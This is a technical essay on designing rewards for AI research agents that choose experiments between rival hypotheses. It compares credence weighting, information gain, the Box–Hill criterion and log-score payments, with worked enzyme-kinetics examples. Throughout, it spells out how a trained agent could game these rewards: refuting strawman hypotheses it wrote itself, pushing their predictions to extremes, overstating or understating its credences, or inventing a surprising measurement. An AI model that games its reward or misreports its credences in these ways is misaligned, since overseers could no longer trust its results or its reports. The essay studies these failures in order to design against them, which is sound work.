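# Weighting Experiment Rewards by the Credence of Each Rival Hypothesis

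## Paying an agent for experiments that separate its own hypotheses

An AI research agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model (LLM), that proposes hypotheses about a system, chooses experiments to run on it, and revises the hypotheses based on the results. The idea predates LLMs. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to Adam, a robot scientist of the 2000s that worked on yeast genetics. Adam held several competing hypotheses, picked experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with its own laboratory robotics, and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

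When developers train such an agent by reinforcement learning, a reward determines what it works towards. The reward is a number that the overseer (the person, team or system in charge) computes from what the agent did, and training pushes the agent to increase it. Credence weighting is a rule for rewarding experiments that tell rival hypotheses apart. The overseer scales the reward by each rival's credence, meaning how probable the rival was before the experiment. Without the scaling, an agent that writes the rivals itself can earn rewards by refuting hypotheses nobody believed.

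### One law and one rival

A small example from enzyme chemistry illustrates all of this. An enzyme speeds up a reaction that consumes a substance called the substrate. Adding substrate makes the reaction faster, up to a point. The agent favours H1, a law called Michaelis–Menten kinetics, in which the rate rises and then levels off because every enzyme molecule is already occupied. The rival, R, is substrate inhibition, in which extra substrate past some concentration interferes with the enzyme and the rate drops.

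At low concentrations the two laws predict nearly the same curve, so more measurements there would not settle which is right. It is more useful to measure at high concentration, where the rate either holds or drops. Because measurements are noisy, neither law predicts the result with certainty. Suppose the probability of "holds" is 0.9 if H1 is true and 0.1 if R is true. The probability of a result if a given hypothesis is true is called a likelihood.

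Now suppose the priors, the credences before the test, are 0.8 for H1 and 0.2 for R, and that these are the only hypotheses in the pool. Bayes' rule gives the posteriors, the credences after the test, by multiplying each prior by the likelihood of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescaling the products to add up to 1. If the rate holds, the products are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for H1 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for R. Their sum, 0.74, is the overall probability of this result under the pool, and dividing by it gives posteriors of 0.973 for H1 and 0.027 for R. If the rate drops, R rises from 0.2 to 0.692.

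| | Rate holds | Rate drops |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under H1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood under R | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability before the test | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Posterior of H1 | 0.973 | 0.308 |
| Posterior of R | 0.027 | 0.692 |
| Entropy afterwards (0.72 bits before) | 0.18 bits | 0.89 bits |
| KL divergence from prior to posterior | 0.20 bits | 0.82 bits |

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of credences and equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the hypotheses. Two hypotheses at even odds have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The priors here start at 0.72 bits. If the rate holds, entropy falls to 0.18. If the rate drops, entropy rises to 0.89, because the surprising result overturns a fairly confident opinion and leaves a less confident one. A reward equal to the fall in entropy would therefore penalize the agent for the more instructive result.

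KL divergence does not have this problem. It measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, as Σ posterior × log₂(posterior / prior), and it is zero when nothing moved and positive otherwise. The expected result moves the credences by 0.20 bits and the surprising one by 0.82. This quantity, worked out once the result is known, is the realised information gain. (Averaged over the possible results in advance, the fall in entropy and the KL divergence come to the same number, the expected information gain.)

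The last tool is the log score, which rewards honest probabilities. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the credence they gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 0.74 chance that the rate holds. Reporting 0.74 scores log₂ 0.74 = −0.43 if the rate holds and −1.94 if it drops, which averages −0.83. Reporting 0.9 instead scores −0.15 or −3.32, which averages −0.98. The exaggeration lowers the average score by 0.15 bits, which equals the KL divergence between the believed and stated forecasts. No report has a higher average score than the honest one.

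### Why pay for disagreement

Bayes' rule gives a reason to reward experiments that separate an agent's hypotheses. The ratio of H1's credence to R's changes only by the ratio of their likelihoods, so an experiment doesn't change it if both laws predict the same result. An agent rewarded for confirming H1 could keep measuring at low concentration, where both laws predict the same result, and earn the reward every time.

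Agents tend to do this even when they aren't rewarded for it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran LLM agents more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains and had a model label the reasoning steps. The agent gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the traces, made claims it never set out to test in 53%, and changed its mind because of a refutation in only 26%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better, but the problem has not disappeared. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, sorted the failures of an agent running on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and found that in roughly a quarter of them the agent had recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief anyway.

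Better instructions might be an alternative to a reward, and *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea some support. It had eleven LLMs play a classic psychology game in which the player must discover a hidden rule about triples of numbers by proposing triples and hearing whether each one fits. The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and prompts that pushed them towards counterexamples raised the average discovery rate from 42% to 56%. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a set of similar games, also found that this kind of confirmation bias strongly predicts failure. Ríos-García and colleagues, however, found that the scaffold, the surrounding program that prompts the model and routes its tool calls, accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. They conclude that reasoning itself has to become a training target. Prompting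 therefore helps, but it leaves plenty for training to improve.

The ideal behind these methods is much older. In 1890, the geologist Chamberlin, in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, urged investigators to develop several hypotheses at once, so that parental affection for one would not blind them to the rest.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works on this principle. A small LLM drafts many candidate laws, and a larger one condenses them into a primary hypothesis and several alternatives. The system then finds the experimental settings where the candidates' predictions differ most, runs an experiment there, and refits the candidates to all the data so far. On NewtonBench, a set of physical laws altered so that a model cannot recall them, it recovered the right formula 67.6% of the time, against 24.5% for the best competing method.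 On the team's own enzyme benchmark, which includes both laws of the running case, it led only narrowly, with 35.1% against 31.6% for a method that chose experiments using a fixed, hand-written library of mechanisms. Removing the disagreement step substantially lowered performance on all the benchmarks. *ATLAS* (2026) uses the same method to work out how a simulated learner makes its choices.

LLM-AutoSciLab measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms of the candidates' predictions, and it counts every candidate equally, whatever its credence. If three of five candidates predict a rate of 1 and two predict 2, the score is 0.15. If four predict 1 and a single outlandish one predicts 1,000, the score is 1.2. An experiment therefore scores eight times as high for separating the outlier from the rest as for separating the more evenly split candidates. The system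 reduces this problem by discarding candidates that make no sense given the data so far. The LLMs also have no task-specific training and receive no reward for writing an outlandish candidate.

### The loophole

Rewarding a model for questions that separate hypotheses can work well when someone else writes the hypotheses. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM on Twenty Questions, rewarding each question by its expected information gain over a fixed list of 200 animals. The trained model won more games, including games about plants, celebrities and countries, which it had not trained on. But unlike a research agent, which writes its own hypotheses, the model could not add animals to the list.

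Suppose the overseer gives the agent a flat bonus of one point for each rival it refutes. A rival counts as refuted when the result is at least nine times as probable under H1 as under the rival. In the running example, the agent earns its point if the rate holds, which has a probability of 0.74.

The agent can also write a different rival, S, in which the reaction runs fastest with no substrate. It can test S by running the enzyme in a tube without substrate and checking for a reaction. Nobody believes S, so even a credence of 0.01 is too high. As before, the probability of the predicted result, "nothing happens", is 0.9 under H1 and 0.1 under S. The chance of collecting the point is now 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892.

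So the strawman earns the agent more points than the serious rival does. With these likelihoods, a rival of credence c earns 0.9 − 0.8c points on average, which is highest when c is zero. This is because a serious rival might turn out to be true, and then there is no refutation to reward. The agent can also write ten versions of S, each predicting a different high speed for the tube without substrate, and refute all ten with a single run. H1 and R both predict that nothing happens in that tube, so the run earns ten points without helping to decide between H1 and R.

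None of the studies above paid an agent per refutation and observed this behaviour, but the general pattern is familiar. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects anecdotes of agents that maximised a fixed objective and often satisfied the task as written while missing what the researchers wanted. The closest example in research agents comes from *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), in which Du and Chung ran Station, an environment where several LLM agents choose their own questions and publish papers for one another. Du and Chung wrote self-review prompts to counter failings they had seen there, including formally closing off a method "already widely suspected to be futile" and publishing trivial papers to look productive. They don't report how often either happened. Station paid no bounty for refuted hypotheses, which would presumably have made these failings worse.

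King considers it an advantage of science as a field for AI that nature does not try to deceive the experimenter. This applies to the experimental results, but the agent proposes the rival hypotheses itself, and its reward depends on them.

Even an agent that ignored the reward would supply an unrepresentative set of rival hypotheses. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares hypotheses from 26 LLMs, given the research puzzles behind recent preprints, with those of the scientists who wrote the preprints. Every model proposed null hypotheses (claims that there is no effect or no difference) less often than the scientists did, and the models without a reasoning mode produced a narrow range of similar ideas. A null hypothesis is quite often the serious rival to a newly claimed effect. An overseer therefore cannot assume that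 the agent's list is a fair sample of what might be true.

### Weighting by credence, and whose credence

The proposed fix multiplies the bonus for refuting a rival by the rival's credence before the experiment. Refuting R now earns 0.2 points and refuting S earns 0.01. Refuting ten strawmen with a credence of 0.01 each earns 0.1 points in total, half the reward for refuting the one serious rival. If the honest credence in each strawman is closer to one in a million, refuting all ten earns almost nothing.

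Weighting the reward by credence puts into it a number that no experiment produces. Likelihoods are less of a problem, at least for hypotheses precise enough to run as programs, because anyone can run the program to get its prediction. Prior credences can't be obtained this way, and often there are no existing ones to use. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) points out that SciAgents and the Virtual Lab, two multi-agent systems for materials science and biology, keep no explicit posterior over competing mechanisms. Whoever supplies the credences also controls the reward. Setting S's credence to 0.5 instead of 0.01, for example, makes the reward for refuting S larger than the reward for refuting R.

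The agent could assign the credences itself, as in the system of Yu and colleagues, where the same LLM also writes the hypotheses. The overseer could instead fix them in advance, as Kriz and colleagues did when they gave every animal on the list the same prior. A separate model instance could judge each rival, like the "Hypothesis Belief" agent in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which rates a hypothesis before and after the evidence. Or a formula could set each credence, based either on how well the rival fits the data already collected or on how many bits it takes to write the rival down.

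## How credence enters the reward

Multiplying the bonus for refuting a rival hypothesis by that rival's credence is a rule of thumb. If the overseer instead rewards the agent for how much an experiment reveals about which hypothesis is true, the formula already includes the credences, and they cap the agent's reward for refuting a strawman.

Let h be a hypothesis, e an experiment and y its result. The prior credence is p(h), and the likelihood is p(y|h,e). The pooled forecast p(y|e) is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the credences. In the enzyme example, it was 0.74 for "the rate holds". The realised information gain is Σ p(h|y) × log₂ [p(h|y) / p(h)], and the expected gain is its average over all results, weighted by p(y|e).

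Bayes' rule permits two substitutions in that average. The ratio p(h|y) / p(h) equals p(y|h,e) / p(y|e), and the product p(y|e) × p(h|y) equals p(h) × p(y|h,e). Making both, and summing over the results first, gives

Expected information gain = Σ p(h) × KL( p(y|h,e) ‖ p(y|e) ), summed over h.

Here KL(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence of forecast a from forecast b. The expected gain is the sum, over the hypotheses, of each one's credence times the divergence of its forecast from the pooled forecast. In the enzyme example, H1 (the rate levels off) has a credence of 0.8 and a divergence of 0.116 bits, while R (the rate drops) has a credence of 0.2 and a divergence of 1.32 bits. The expected gain is therefore 0.8 × 0.116 + 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.36 bits. R supplies about three quarters of it, because the pooled forecast gives H1 more weight and so is closer to H1's forecast than to R's.

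The strawman S is the hypothesis that the reaction runs fastest with no substrate. At a credence of 0.01 and with the same likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, testing S has an expected gain of 0.025 bits, a fourteenth of the gain from testing R. Under the flat bonus for refutations, testing S earned more than testing R.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived the measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. He intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision, and it depended on a prior from the start. Several statisticians then proposed choosing the experiment that maximises it, as Chaloner and Verdinelli recount in *Bayesian Experimental Design*. When the aim is to choose among hypotheses, the measure is also called the mutual information between the hypothesis and the result. *Optimal Bayesian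 design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) calls it the most popular criterion for this purpose.

Rearranging the expected gain shows why noise alone earns no reward. *A Simulation Optimization Approach to Optimal Experimental Design for Symbolic Discovery* (Clarkson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gain as the entropy of the pooled forecast minus the average entropy of the separate forecasts. For the enzyme test, that is 0.83 − 0.47 = 0.36 bits. A coin toss has a very uncertain result, but every hypothesis forecasts the same uncertainty, so the difference is zero. The paper uses the measure to choose among candidate formulas for a noisy system. It assumes that the noise is the same at every setting, so it can drop the second term and look for the setting where the pooled forecast is most uncertain. If the noise varied, an overseer who dropped that term would reward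 experiments for being noisy.

One objection to rewarding information at all is that the experiment with the larger expected information gain can lead to the right conclusion less often, as *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) points out. For example, two hypotheses have even odds. Experiment A gives the correct answer 80% of the time and the wrong one otherwise, with no sign of which has happened. Experiment B settles the question half the time and otherwise yields nothing, which leaves a guess, so it leads to the right answer 75% of the time. A's expected gain is 0.28 bits and B's is 0.5, yet A is better for a single experiment followed by a verdict. Running each experiment twice raises B to 87.5% but leaves A at 80%, because two conflicting answers from A cancel out. A research agent can usually run another experiment, so the objection has less force here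 than in a one-off test.

### The ceiling

The expected gain is also the average fall in entropy. Entropy is never negative, so it can fall by at most its starting value, and the expected gain can't exceed the entropy of the prior.

The formula also limits how much each hypothesis can contribute to the reward. The pooled forecast includes h's forecast with weight p(h), so p(y|e) is at least p(h) × p(y|h,e), and the ratio p(y|h,e) / p(y|e) inside the KL divergence is at most 1 / p(h). Hypothesis h therefore contributes at most p(h) × log₂ [1 / p(h)] bits, however unusual its prediction. For a hypothesis with a credence of 0.001, the limit is about 0.01 bits.

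A decisive test, one whose result leaves no doubt, reaches the ceiling. The table shows the reward for a decisive test of a single rival when the rest of the credence is on H1.

| Credence of the rival | Expected gain | Gain if the test refutes the rival | Gain if the test vindicates it | Share of expected gain due to vindication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.469 bits | 0.152 bits | 3.32 bits | 71% |
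| 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 0.0145 bits | 6.64 bits | 82% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 bits | 0.0014 bits | 9.97 bits | 87% |

Refuting a rival of credence c earns a reward of log₂ [1 / (1 − c)], which is close to 1.44 × c for small c. This is almost exactly the rule of thumb, which gives a bonus proportional to the credence of the refuted rival. When the rival turns out to be true (fourth column), the rule of thumb gives nothing, whereas information gain gives log₂ (1 / c), the largest reward available.

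An agent gains little by writing the same strawman in many versions. If it splits S into ten versions that share the credence of 0.01 equally, one run that refutes all ten still earns 0.0145 bits, because the gain depends only on the total credence removed. The expected gain rises from 0.081 to 0.114 bits, because the run would also reveal which version was right if one of them were. This limit depends on the credences adding up to 1. An overseer who gave every new version a fresh 0.01 without lowering any other credence would reopen the loophole.

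### Rewarding the forecast or the result

The overseer can set the reward to the expected gain when the agent chooses the experiment, or to the realised gain when the result comes in. If each rival is true as often as its credence implies, the two rewards are equal on average. For a rival with credence 0.01, that average is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.081 bits.

But the agent that writes a strawman does so because it expects the strawman to fail, and for that agent the two rewards are far apart. The expected gain is 0.081 bits whatever happens in the laboratory. Thirteen such tests, each of a fresh strawman, earn slightly more than one decisive test between two hypotheses at even odds. Under realised gain, the agent gets the refutation payment of 0.0145 bits each time, and it needs 69 strawmen to earn the same single bit. Most of the value of testing an improbable rival lies in the small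 chance that it is right, and expected gain pays out that value even when the chance is not real. (How much an agent can make from knowing more than the credences reflect depends on whose credences the formula uses.)

Realised gain also has drawbacks, the first being that it adds noise to training. A test of the rival with credence 0.01 yields 0.0145 bits in 99 runs out of 100 and 6.64 bits in the other. The standard deviation is 0.66 bits, eight times the average, so it would take many runs to estimate the test's value. Expected gain avoids this noise because it gives the test the same reward whatever the result.

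Realised gain also gives the agent an incentive to favour a particular result. Confirming the rival with credence 0.01 brings 458 times the reward for refuting it, so a contaminated sample or an invented measurement that seems to overturn the accepted law can produce a very large reward. Using accurate error rates in the likelihoods reduces this incentive. If the test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the surprising result raises the rival's credence only from 0.01 to 0.083, and the reward is 0.15 bits, about sixteen times that for the expected result. An overseer can also withhold the reward for a surprise until someone else has repeated the measurement. Expected gain needs neither precaution because the result doesn't affect it, but this also means that experimental results can't correct it when the credences or forecasts are wrong.

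When an agent writes its own rival hypotheses, realised gain seems the better starting point for the reward. Its weaknesses are familiar and have familiar remedies, such as more runs and replication. Rewarding expected gain leaves the overseer relying entirely on the numbers used to calculate it.

### The Box–Hill criterion

Both versions need the pooled forecast, and that used to be a practical obstacle. When measurements are continuous, with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the pooled forecast is a mixture of several bell curves, and the entropy of such a mixture has no simple formula. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, were concerned with research that aims to discover the mechanism behind a phenomenon when theory suggests several. They wanted to maximise the expected fall in entropy, and they replaced it with an upper bound that is easy to compute:

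The reward D weights the divergence between each pair of rival hypotheses by the product of their credences: D = Σ p(i) × p(j) × [ KL(i ‖ j) + KL(j ‖ i) ], summed over all pairs of hypotheses i and j, where p(i) is the credence in hypothesis i and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes the two hypotheses predict.

The bracketed term is the two-way KL divergence between the two hypotheses' forecasts, and its weight is the product of their credences. *Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments* (Sidik, 1972) gives the derivation, which replaces each hypothesis's distance from the pooled forecast with its credence-weighted average distance from the individual forecasts. By a standard inequality, this average is never smaller than the distance it replaces, so D is never below the expected information gain.

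Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, give a more intuitive reading. If an experimenter knew that hypothesis i was true, it would make sense to look for evidence against each alternative j in proportion to j's credence. Since i is true only with probability p(i), the experimenter weights the result for each i by p(i) and sums over all i.

For Gaussian forecasts with equal noise, the two-way divergence is the squared distance between the two predictions, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The divergence is in nats because it uses natural logarithms, and one nat equals 1.44 bits. Anyone can calculate the divergence by hand from the two predictions and the noise level, which explains much of the criterion's appeal.

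The criterion also works well in simulations. Meeter and his co-authors compared it with Herman Chernoff's procedure, which treats the leading hypothesis as true and picks the experiments that do best against its least favourable alternative. To find the one odd coin among three, the Box–Hill criterion needed 140 tosses on average and Chernoff's procedure needed 201, although a modified version of Chernoff's procedure needed only 115. Box–Hill made fewer errors and needed fewer observations when telling an exponential curve from polynomials. In Sidik's simulations of a similar criterion on sets of linear models, the credence of the true model rose fairly quickly to nearly 1.

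In all these simulations, however, the researchers had fixed the hypotheses beforehand. No one taking part could gain by adding a bad one.

### Why an extreme strawman earns again

The bound can be arbitrarily loose. In the enzyme example, D is 0.81 bits, more than twice the expected gain of 0.36 bits and more than the 0.72 bits of uncertainty before the test. Expected information gain has a ceiling because it compares each hypothesis with a pooled forecast that already includes that hypothesis. The Box–Hill criterion compares hypotheses directly with each other, using the two-way KL divergence, which has no upper limit. If one hypothesis assigns zero probability to a result that is possible under another, the divergence and the score are infinite, even at a credence of one in a million.

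Gaussian forecasts avoid infinities but not the underlying problem. Suppose a rival with a credence of 0.001 predicts a value 100 standard deviations from H1's prediction. The two-way divergence is 100² = 10,000 nats and the weight is 0.001 × 0.999, so the score is about 10 nats. The mutual information for this test is at most 0.008 nats, less than a thousandth of that score. A test between two hypotheses at even odds would need predictions 6.3 standard deviations apart to score 10 nats, and serious rivals are often much closer.

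The weight is proportional to the credence, while the divergence grows with the square of the distance between the predictions. An agent can therefore make up for a credence a hundred times lower by moving the prediction ten times further away, which only requires writing down a different number. The benchmark in the next table is a test between two hypotheses at even odds whose predictions lie 4 standard deviations apart, which scores 4 nats.

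| Credence of the strawman | Distance at which it also scores 4 nats | Most that mutual information allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 standard deviations | 0.33 nats |
| 0.01 | 20 standard deviations | 0.056 nats |
| 0.001 | 63 standard deviations | 0.008 nats |
| 0.000001 | 2,000 standard deviations | 0.000015 nats |

Meeter and his co-authors noticed the weakness a year after the criterion appeared. They thought it strange to maximise an upper bound on the information rather than a lower one, and they warned that a large divergence could outweigh small credences and lead to experiments on hypotheses that earlier data had nearly ruled out. They had in mind a mistake that an honest experimenter might make by accident. An agent in training would find the weakness by trial and error, because its reward rises whenever a strawman hypothesis makes a more extreme prediction.

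With only two hypotheses, the credences have no effect on which experiment wins, because the factor p(1) × p(2) is the same for every experiment. The weights in the Box–Hill criterion therefore don't help an agent choose a better test of a given rival. They matter when the agent chooses which rival to write, but a prediction far from the other hypothesis's can cancel their effect.

The Box–Hill score's lack of an upper limit causes trouble even when the hypotheses are proposed honestly. *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018), a paper on software for choosing experiments, compares several criteria on four equally weighted models. With constant noise, the Box–Hill score is highest at the setting where the models fall into two pairs with identical predictions within each pair, because the pairs are far apart there. Suppose the pairs lie 20 standard deviations apart. The experiment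 is worth 1 bit, since it identifies only the pair, but its Box–Hill score is 100 nats. An experiment that spaced the four predictions evenly, 6 standard deviations apart, would be worth almost 2 bits, because it would nearly always identify the model, but it would score only 45 nats. Olofsson and colleagues report the engineer Guido Buzzi-Ferraris's argument that separating groups cleanly can be more practical than separating every model partially. That is a fair point when the noise is large, but at 6 standard deviations the separation of every model is already close to complete.

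### Cheap substitutes for mutual information

Many scores for disagreement have the same defect, including some that are simpler and older than Box–Hill. The earliest that Olofsson and colleagues list, from 1965, is the squared distance between predictions, which ignores both noise and credence. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) shows that if two models have the same noise and the credences are left out, the Box–Hill criterion reduces to this squared distance divided by the noise variance, plus a constant.

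LLM-AutoSciLab's score grows more slowly with distance but has no ceiling either, so one outlier among five candidate laws can score far higher than a three-to-two split. Mutual information reverses this order if the measurement is precise enough to tell the two sides of the split apart. Even when every candidate has a credence of 0.2, the split is worth 0.97 bits and the outlier 0.72. Lowering the outlier's credence to 0.001 reduces its value to 0.011 bits. Part of the correction therefore comes from the ceiling on mutual information and the rest from the credences. A plain disagreement score includes neither a ceiling nor credences.

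Substitutes for mutual information are reasonable when the predictions are close together. For two Gaussian forecasts less than about one standard deviation apart, the Box–Hill score is roughly twice the mutual information, and a constant factor doesn't change which experiment ranks first. The approximation fails when the predictions are far apart, as they would be if an agent added strawman hypotheses to increase its reward.

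Capping the score at the entropy of the prior doesn't fix this when there is genuine uncertainty among the other hypotheses in the pool. Suppose H1 has a credence of 0.5, R has 0.499 and an extreme strawman has 0.001. The entropy is about 1 bit, nearly all of it from the uncertainty between H1 and R. A test that separates only the strawman from the others would reach the cap and earn the full bit, although it is worth only 0.011 bits.

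A better repair appears in *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022), which compares ways of choosing measurements to tell two statistical models apart. One of its formulas is

The reward is −Σ p(i) × ln [ Σ p(j) × exp( −KL(i ‖ j) ) ], where p(i) is the credence in hypothesis i, the outer sum is over i, and the inner sum is over j.

The exponential turns a huge divergence into a number close to zero, so beyond a certain distance a more extreme prediction adds nothing. The inner sum always includes i itself, with weight p(i), and this limits each hypothesis to the same maximum as in mutual information. For the strawman 100 standard deviations away the formula gives 0.008 nats, and for the enzyme test it gives 0.52 bits, between the true 0.36 and Box–Hill's 0.81. (The paper presents the formula as a lower bound on the expected gain. By Jensen's inequality it is an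 upper bound, though a tighter one than Box–Hill.)

The cap seems to make little difference to accuracy in ordinary use. In the paper's simulations, with both models at even odds, five measurements chosen by the capped formula identified the right model 59.5% of the time, against 58% for the uncapped divergence. With fifty measurements, the figures were 94% and 95.5%. Each figure comes from 200 simulated data sets, so the differences are too small to favour either formula.

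The overseer often needs no substitute for the mutual information. Olofsson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that estimating the best next experiment by brute-force simulation could take days or weeks even for small problems, but that time goes mostly to searching over many settings and unknown parameters. When the agent has already chosen an experiment with a single numerical result, and each hypothesis is a program that states a forecast, the overseer can compute the mutual information with one short numerical integral. For harder cases, *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) trains a machine-learning model on simulated data to estimate the expected information gain. This method works for any theory that can generate data. Valentin and colleagues used it to design experiments on how people choose between options with uncertain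 rewards, and their designs identified the best model of each person's behaviour more efficiently than the usual designs did.

### What equal weights do

Designers often weight all hypotheses equally instead of estimating credences. This is harmless when the agent cannot add hypotheses, as in the Twenty Questions training with its 200 animals. Equal weighting is also common in statistics, where a researcher may have two models and no reason to prefer either.

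If an agent writes its own rival hypotheses, equal weights can reward it more for refuting strawmen than for refuting a credible rival, even if the overseer uses mutual information with its ceiling intact. Suppose H1, R and ten strawmen each have a credence of 1/12. A single run in the tube without substrate refutes all ten strawmen and earns log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Refuting R alone earns log₂ (12/11) = 0.13 bits, a twentieth as much. If R has its earlier credence of 0.2 and each strawman has a credence of one in a million, refuting R earns 0.32 bits and refuting all ten strawmen earns 0.000014. Under equal weights, the agent can also raise the ceiling by writing more hypotheses, because the ceiling for M hypotheses is log₂ M.

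Equal weights also ignore what earlier experiments have settled. Shah and Kartik analyse a case in which models disagree about d mechanisms, of which k are still unresolved. They prove that, among randomly generated experiments, the one with the largest total disagreement has on average only a fraction k/d of that disagreement on the unresolved mechanisms. In their simulations of a chain of linked processes with two mechanisms, picking the experiment with the largest disagreement did as well as their own method, which tracks what remains unresolved. With eight mechanisms, it found the best available experiment in 2% of trials, compared with 65% for their method. An agent that keeps an explicit posterior over its hypotheses, as the Model Discovery Agent does, has a similar record of what remains unresolved in its credences.

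A compromise is to give equal weight to every hypothesis that passes a test of fit and none to the rest. Buzzi-Ferraris and a colleague proposed such a test in 1983, and Olofsson and colleagues include it among the weighting options for their own criterion. The test removes rivals that contradict the data, but a strawman keeps its full weight if it agrees with every measurement so far and makes its absurd prediction only at settings nobody has measured.

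## When the agent states the credences itself

An overseer might ask the agent that writes a rival hypothesis for its credence in that hypothesis, since the agent is often well placed to judge. But the reward then depends on the number the agent gives.

Suppose earlier measurements have nearly ruled out substrate inhibition (R), so the agent's honest credences are 0.01 for R and 0.99 for H1. A decisive test of R then has an expected information gain of 0.081 bits. If the agent instead reports 0.5 for R, the formula gives 1 bit for the same experiment, about twelve times as much. The result won't expose the false report, because a rival with an honest credence of 0.5 also turns out to be false half the time.

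Realised gain is worse than expected gain here, although it was the better choice when the credences came from somewhere else. Like expected gain, it gives a reward of 1 bit when the agent reports a credence of 0.5, whichever hypothesis wins, but it gives more if the agent exaggerates further. If the agent expects R to be refuted 99 times in 100 but reports a credence of 0.99 in R, refuting R raises the credence in H1 from 0.01 to 1 and the reward is 6.64 bits. Expected gain can't exceed 1 bit when there are only two hypotheses.

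### Paying for the rise in log credence

One possible fix is to use the log score, which rewards honest forecasts. The overseer waits until it is clear which hypothesis, h*, is true, then rewards each experiment by how much it raised the log of the agent's credence in h*. If p_t(h*) is the credence after experiment t, the reward for that experiment is log₂ p_t(h*) − log₂ p_{t−1}(h*). Exaggerating how much an experiment settled now lowers the agent's reward on average, because the reward depends on which hypothesis proved true.

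Over a run of T experiments, each credence between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, and the sum telescopes to

Total payment = log₂ p_T(h*) − log₂ p_0(h*).

If H1 is true and the agent's credence in it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.95, then to 1, the three rewards are 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07 bits, which add up to 1 bit. A single experiment that raised the credence from 0.5 to 1 would receive the same total reward.

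The first term of the total is an ordinary log score for the final report, so the agent maximizes its expected value by reporting honestly. The second term is a log score for the opening report with its sign reversed, so an honest opening report gives the lowest expected value. The agent therefore gains by initially understating its credence in the hypothesis it expects to prove true. The next table shows the rewards for an agent whose honest opening credence in H1 is 0.99, when the experiments leave it certain which hypothesis is true.

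| Opening credence reported for H1 | Total if H1 is true | Total if R is true | Average the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.0014 bits | 9.97 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 0.99 (honest) | 0.0145 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.081 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 0.0145 bits | 6.58 bits |

If H1 is true, an agent that states an initial credence of 0.5 in H1 instead of 0.99 earns an extra 0.985 bits. Any other report earns more on average than the honest one, by the KL divergence between the honest and the stated credences.

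Prediction markets use the same formula without this problem. A trader who moves the market's probability for the outcome that occurs from p to p′ receives a multiple of log(p′/p), so each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains. The market maker sets the opening forecast, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009), so no trader can profit by choosing a bad one. A trader who considers only the current round does best by moving the forecast to their own belief. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) relies on this property in a market where LLM agents trade. A research agent that reports all the credences itself is both the market maker and the only trader, so it can profit from a bad opening forecast.

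The cancellation also means that the reports between the first and the last have no effect on the total, so the agent has no reason to make them carefully. An overseer can give it one by rewarding later experiments slightly less than earlier ones. Each intermediate report then has a small positive weight, but the opening report's weight still has the wrong sign.

The formula also needs someone to establish which hypothesis is true, and in research that may never happen. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a market that can settle this using evidence the traders submit. After a fixed number of submissions, the market picks a verdict at random, giving better odds to alternatives that more of the evidence supports. They prove that reporting honestly and submitting all one's evidence is at most slightly worse than the best strategy. The proof depends on limiting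 how much one trader can shift the verdict by withholding evidence. An agent that runs every experiment itself supplies all the evidence, so the guarantee would be weak in that case.

When the overseer trains the agent on problems with known answers, h* is available from the start. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained small LLMs on Twenty Questions. In addition to a reward for winning, they rewarded each question by the rise in the model's own log probability of the secret word. Their larger model, with 4 billion parameters, won 33.7% of test games, compared with 24.4% for standard training without the reward for questions.

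In that system, however, the model doesn't state its credence. The training program reads the probability directly from the model's output layer, and the training method compares sixteen attempts at the same secret word. All sixteen start from the same opening probability, so a low one gives no attempt an advantage over the others. A credence that the model writes out as text would vary between attempts, and training would favour those that happened to open low. (*CIGPO* (2026), a similar method for agents that read documents, takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model, so that training cannot shift them at all.)

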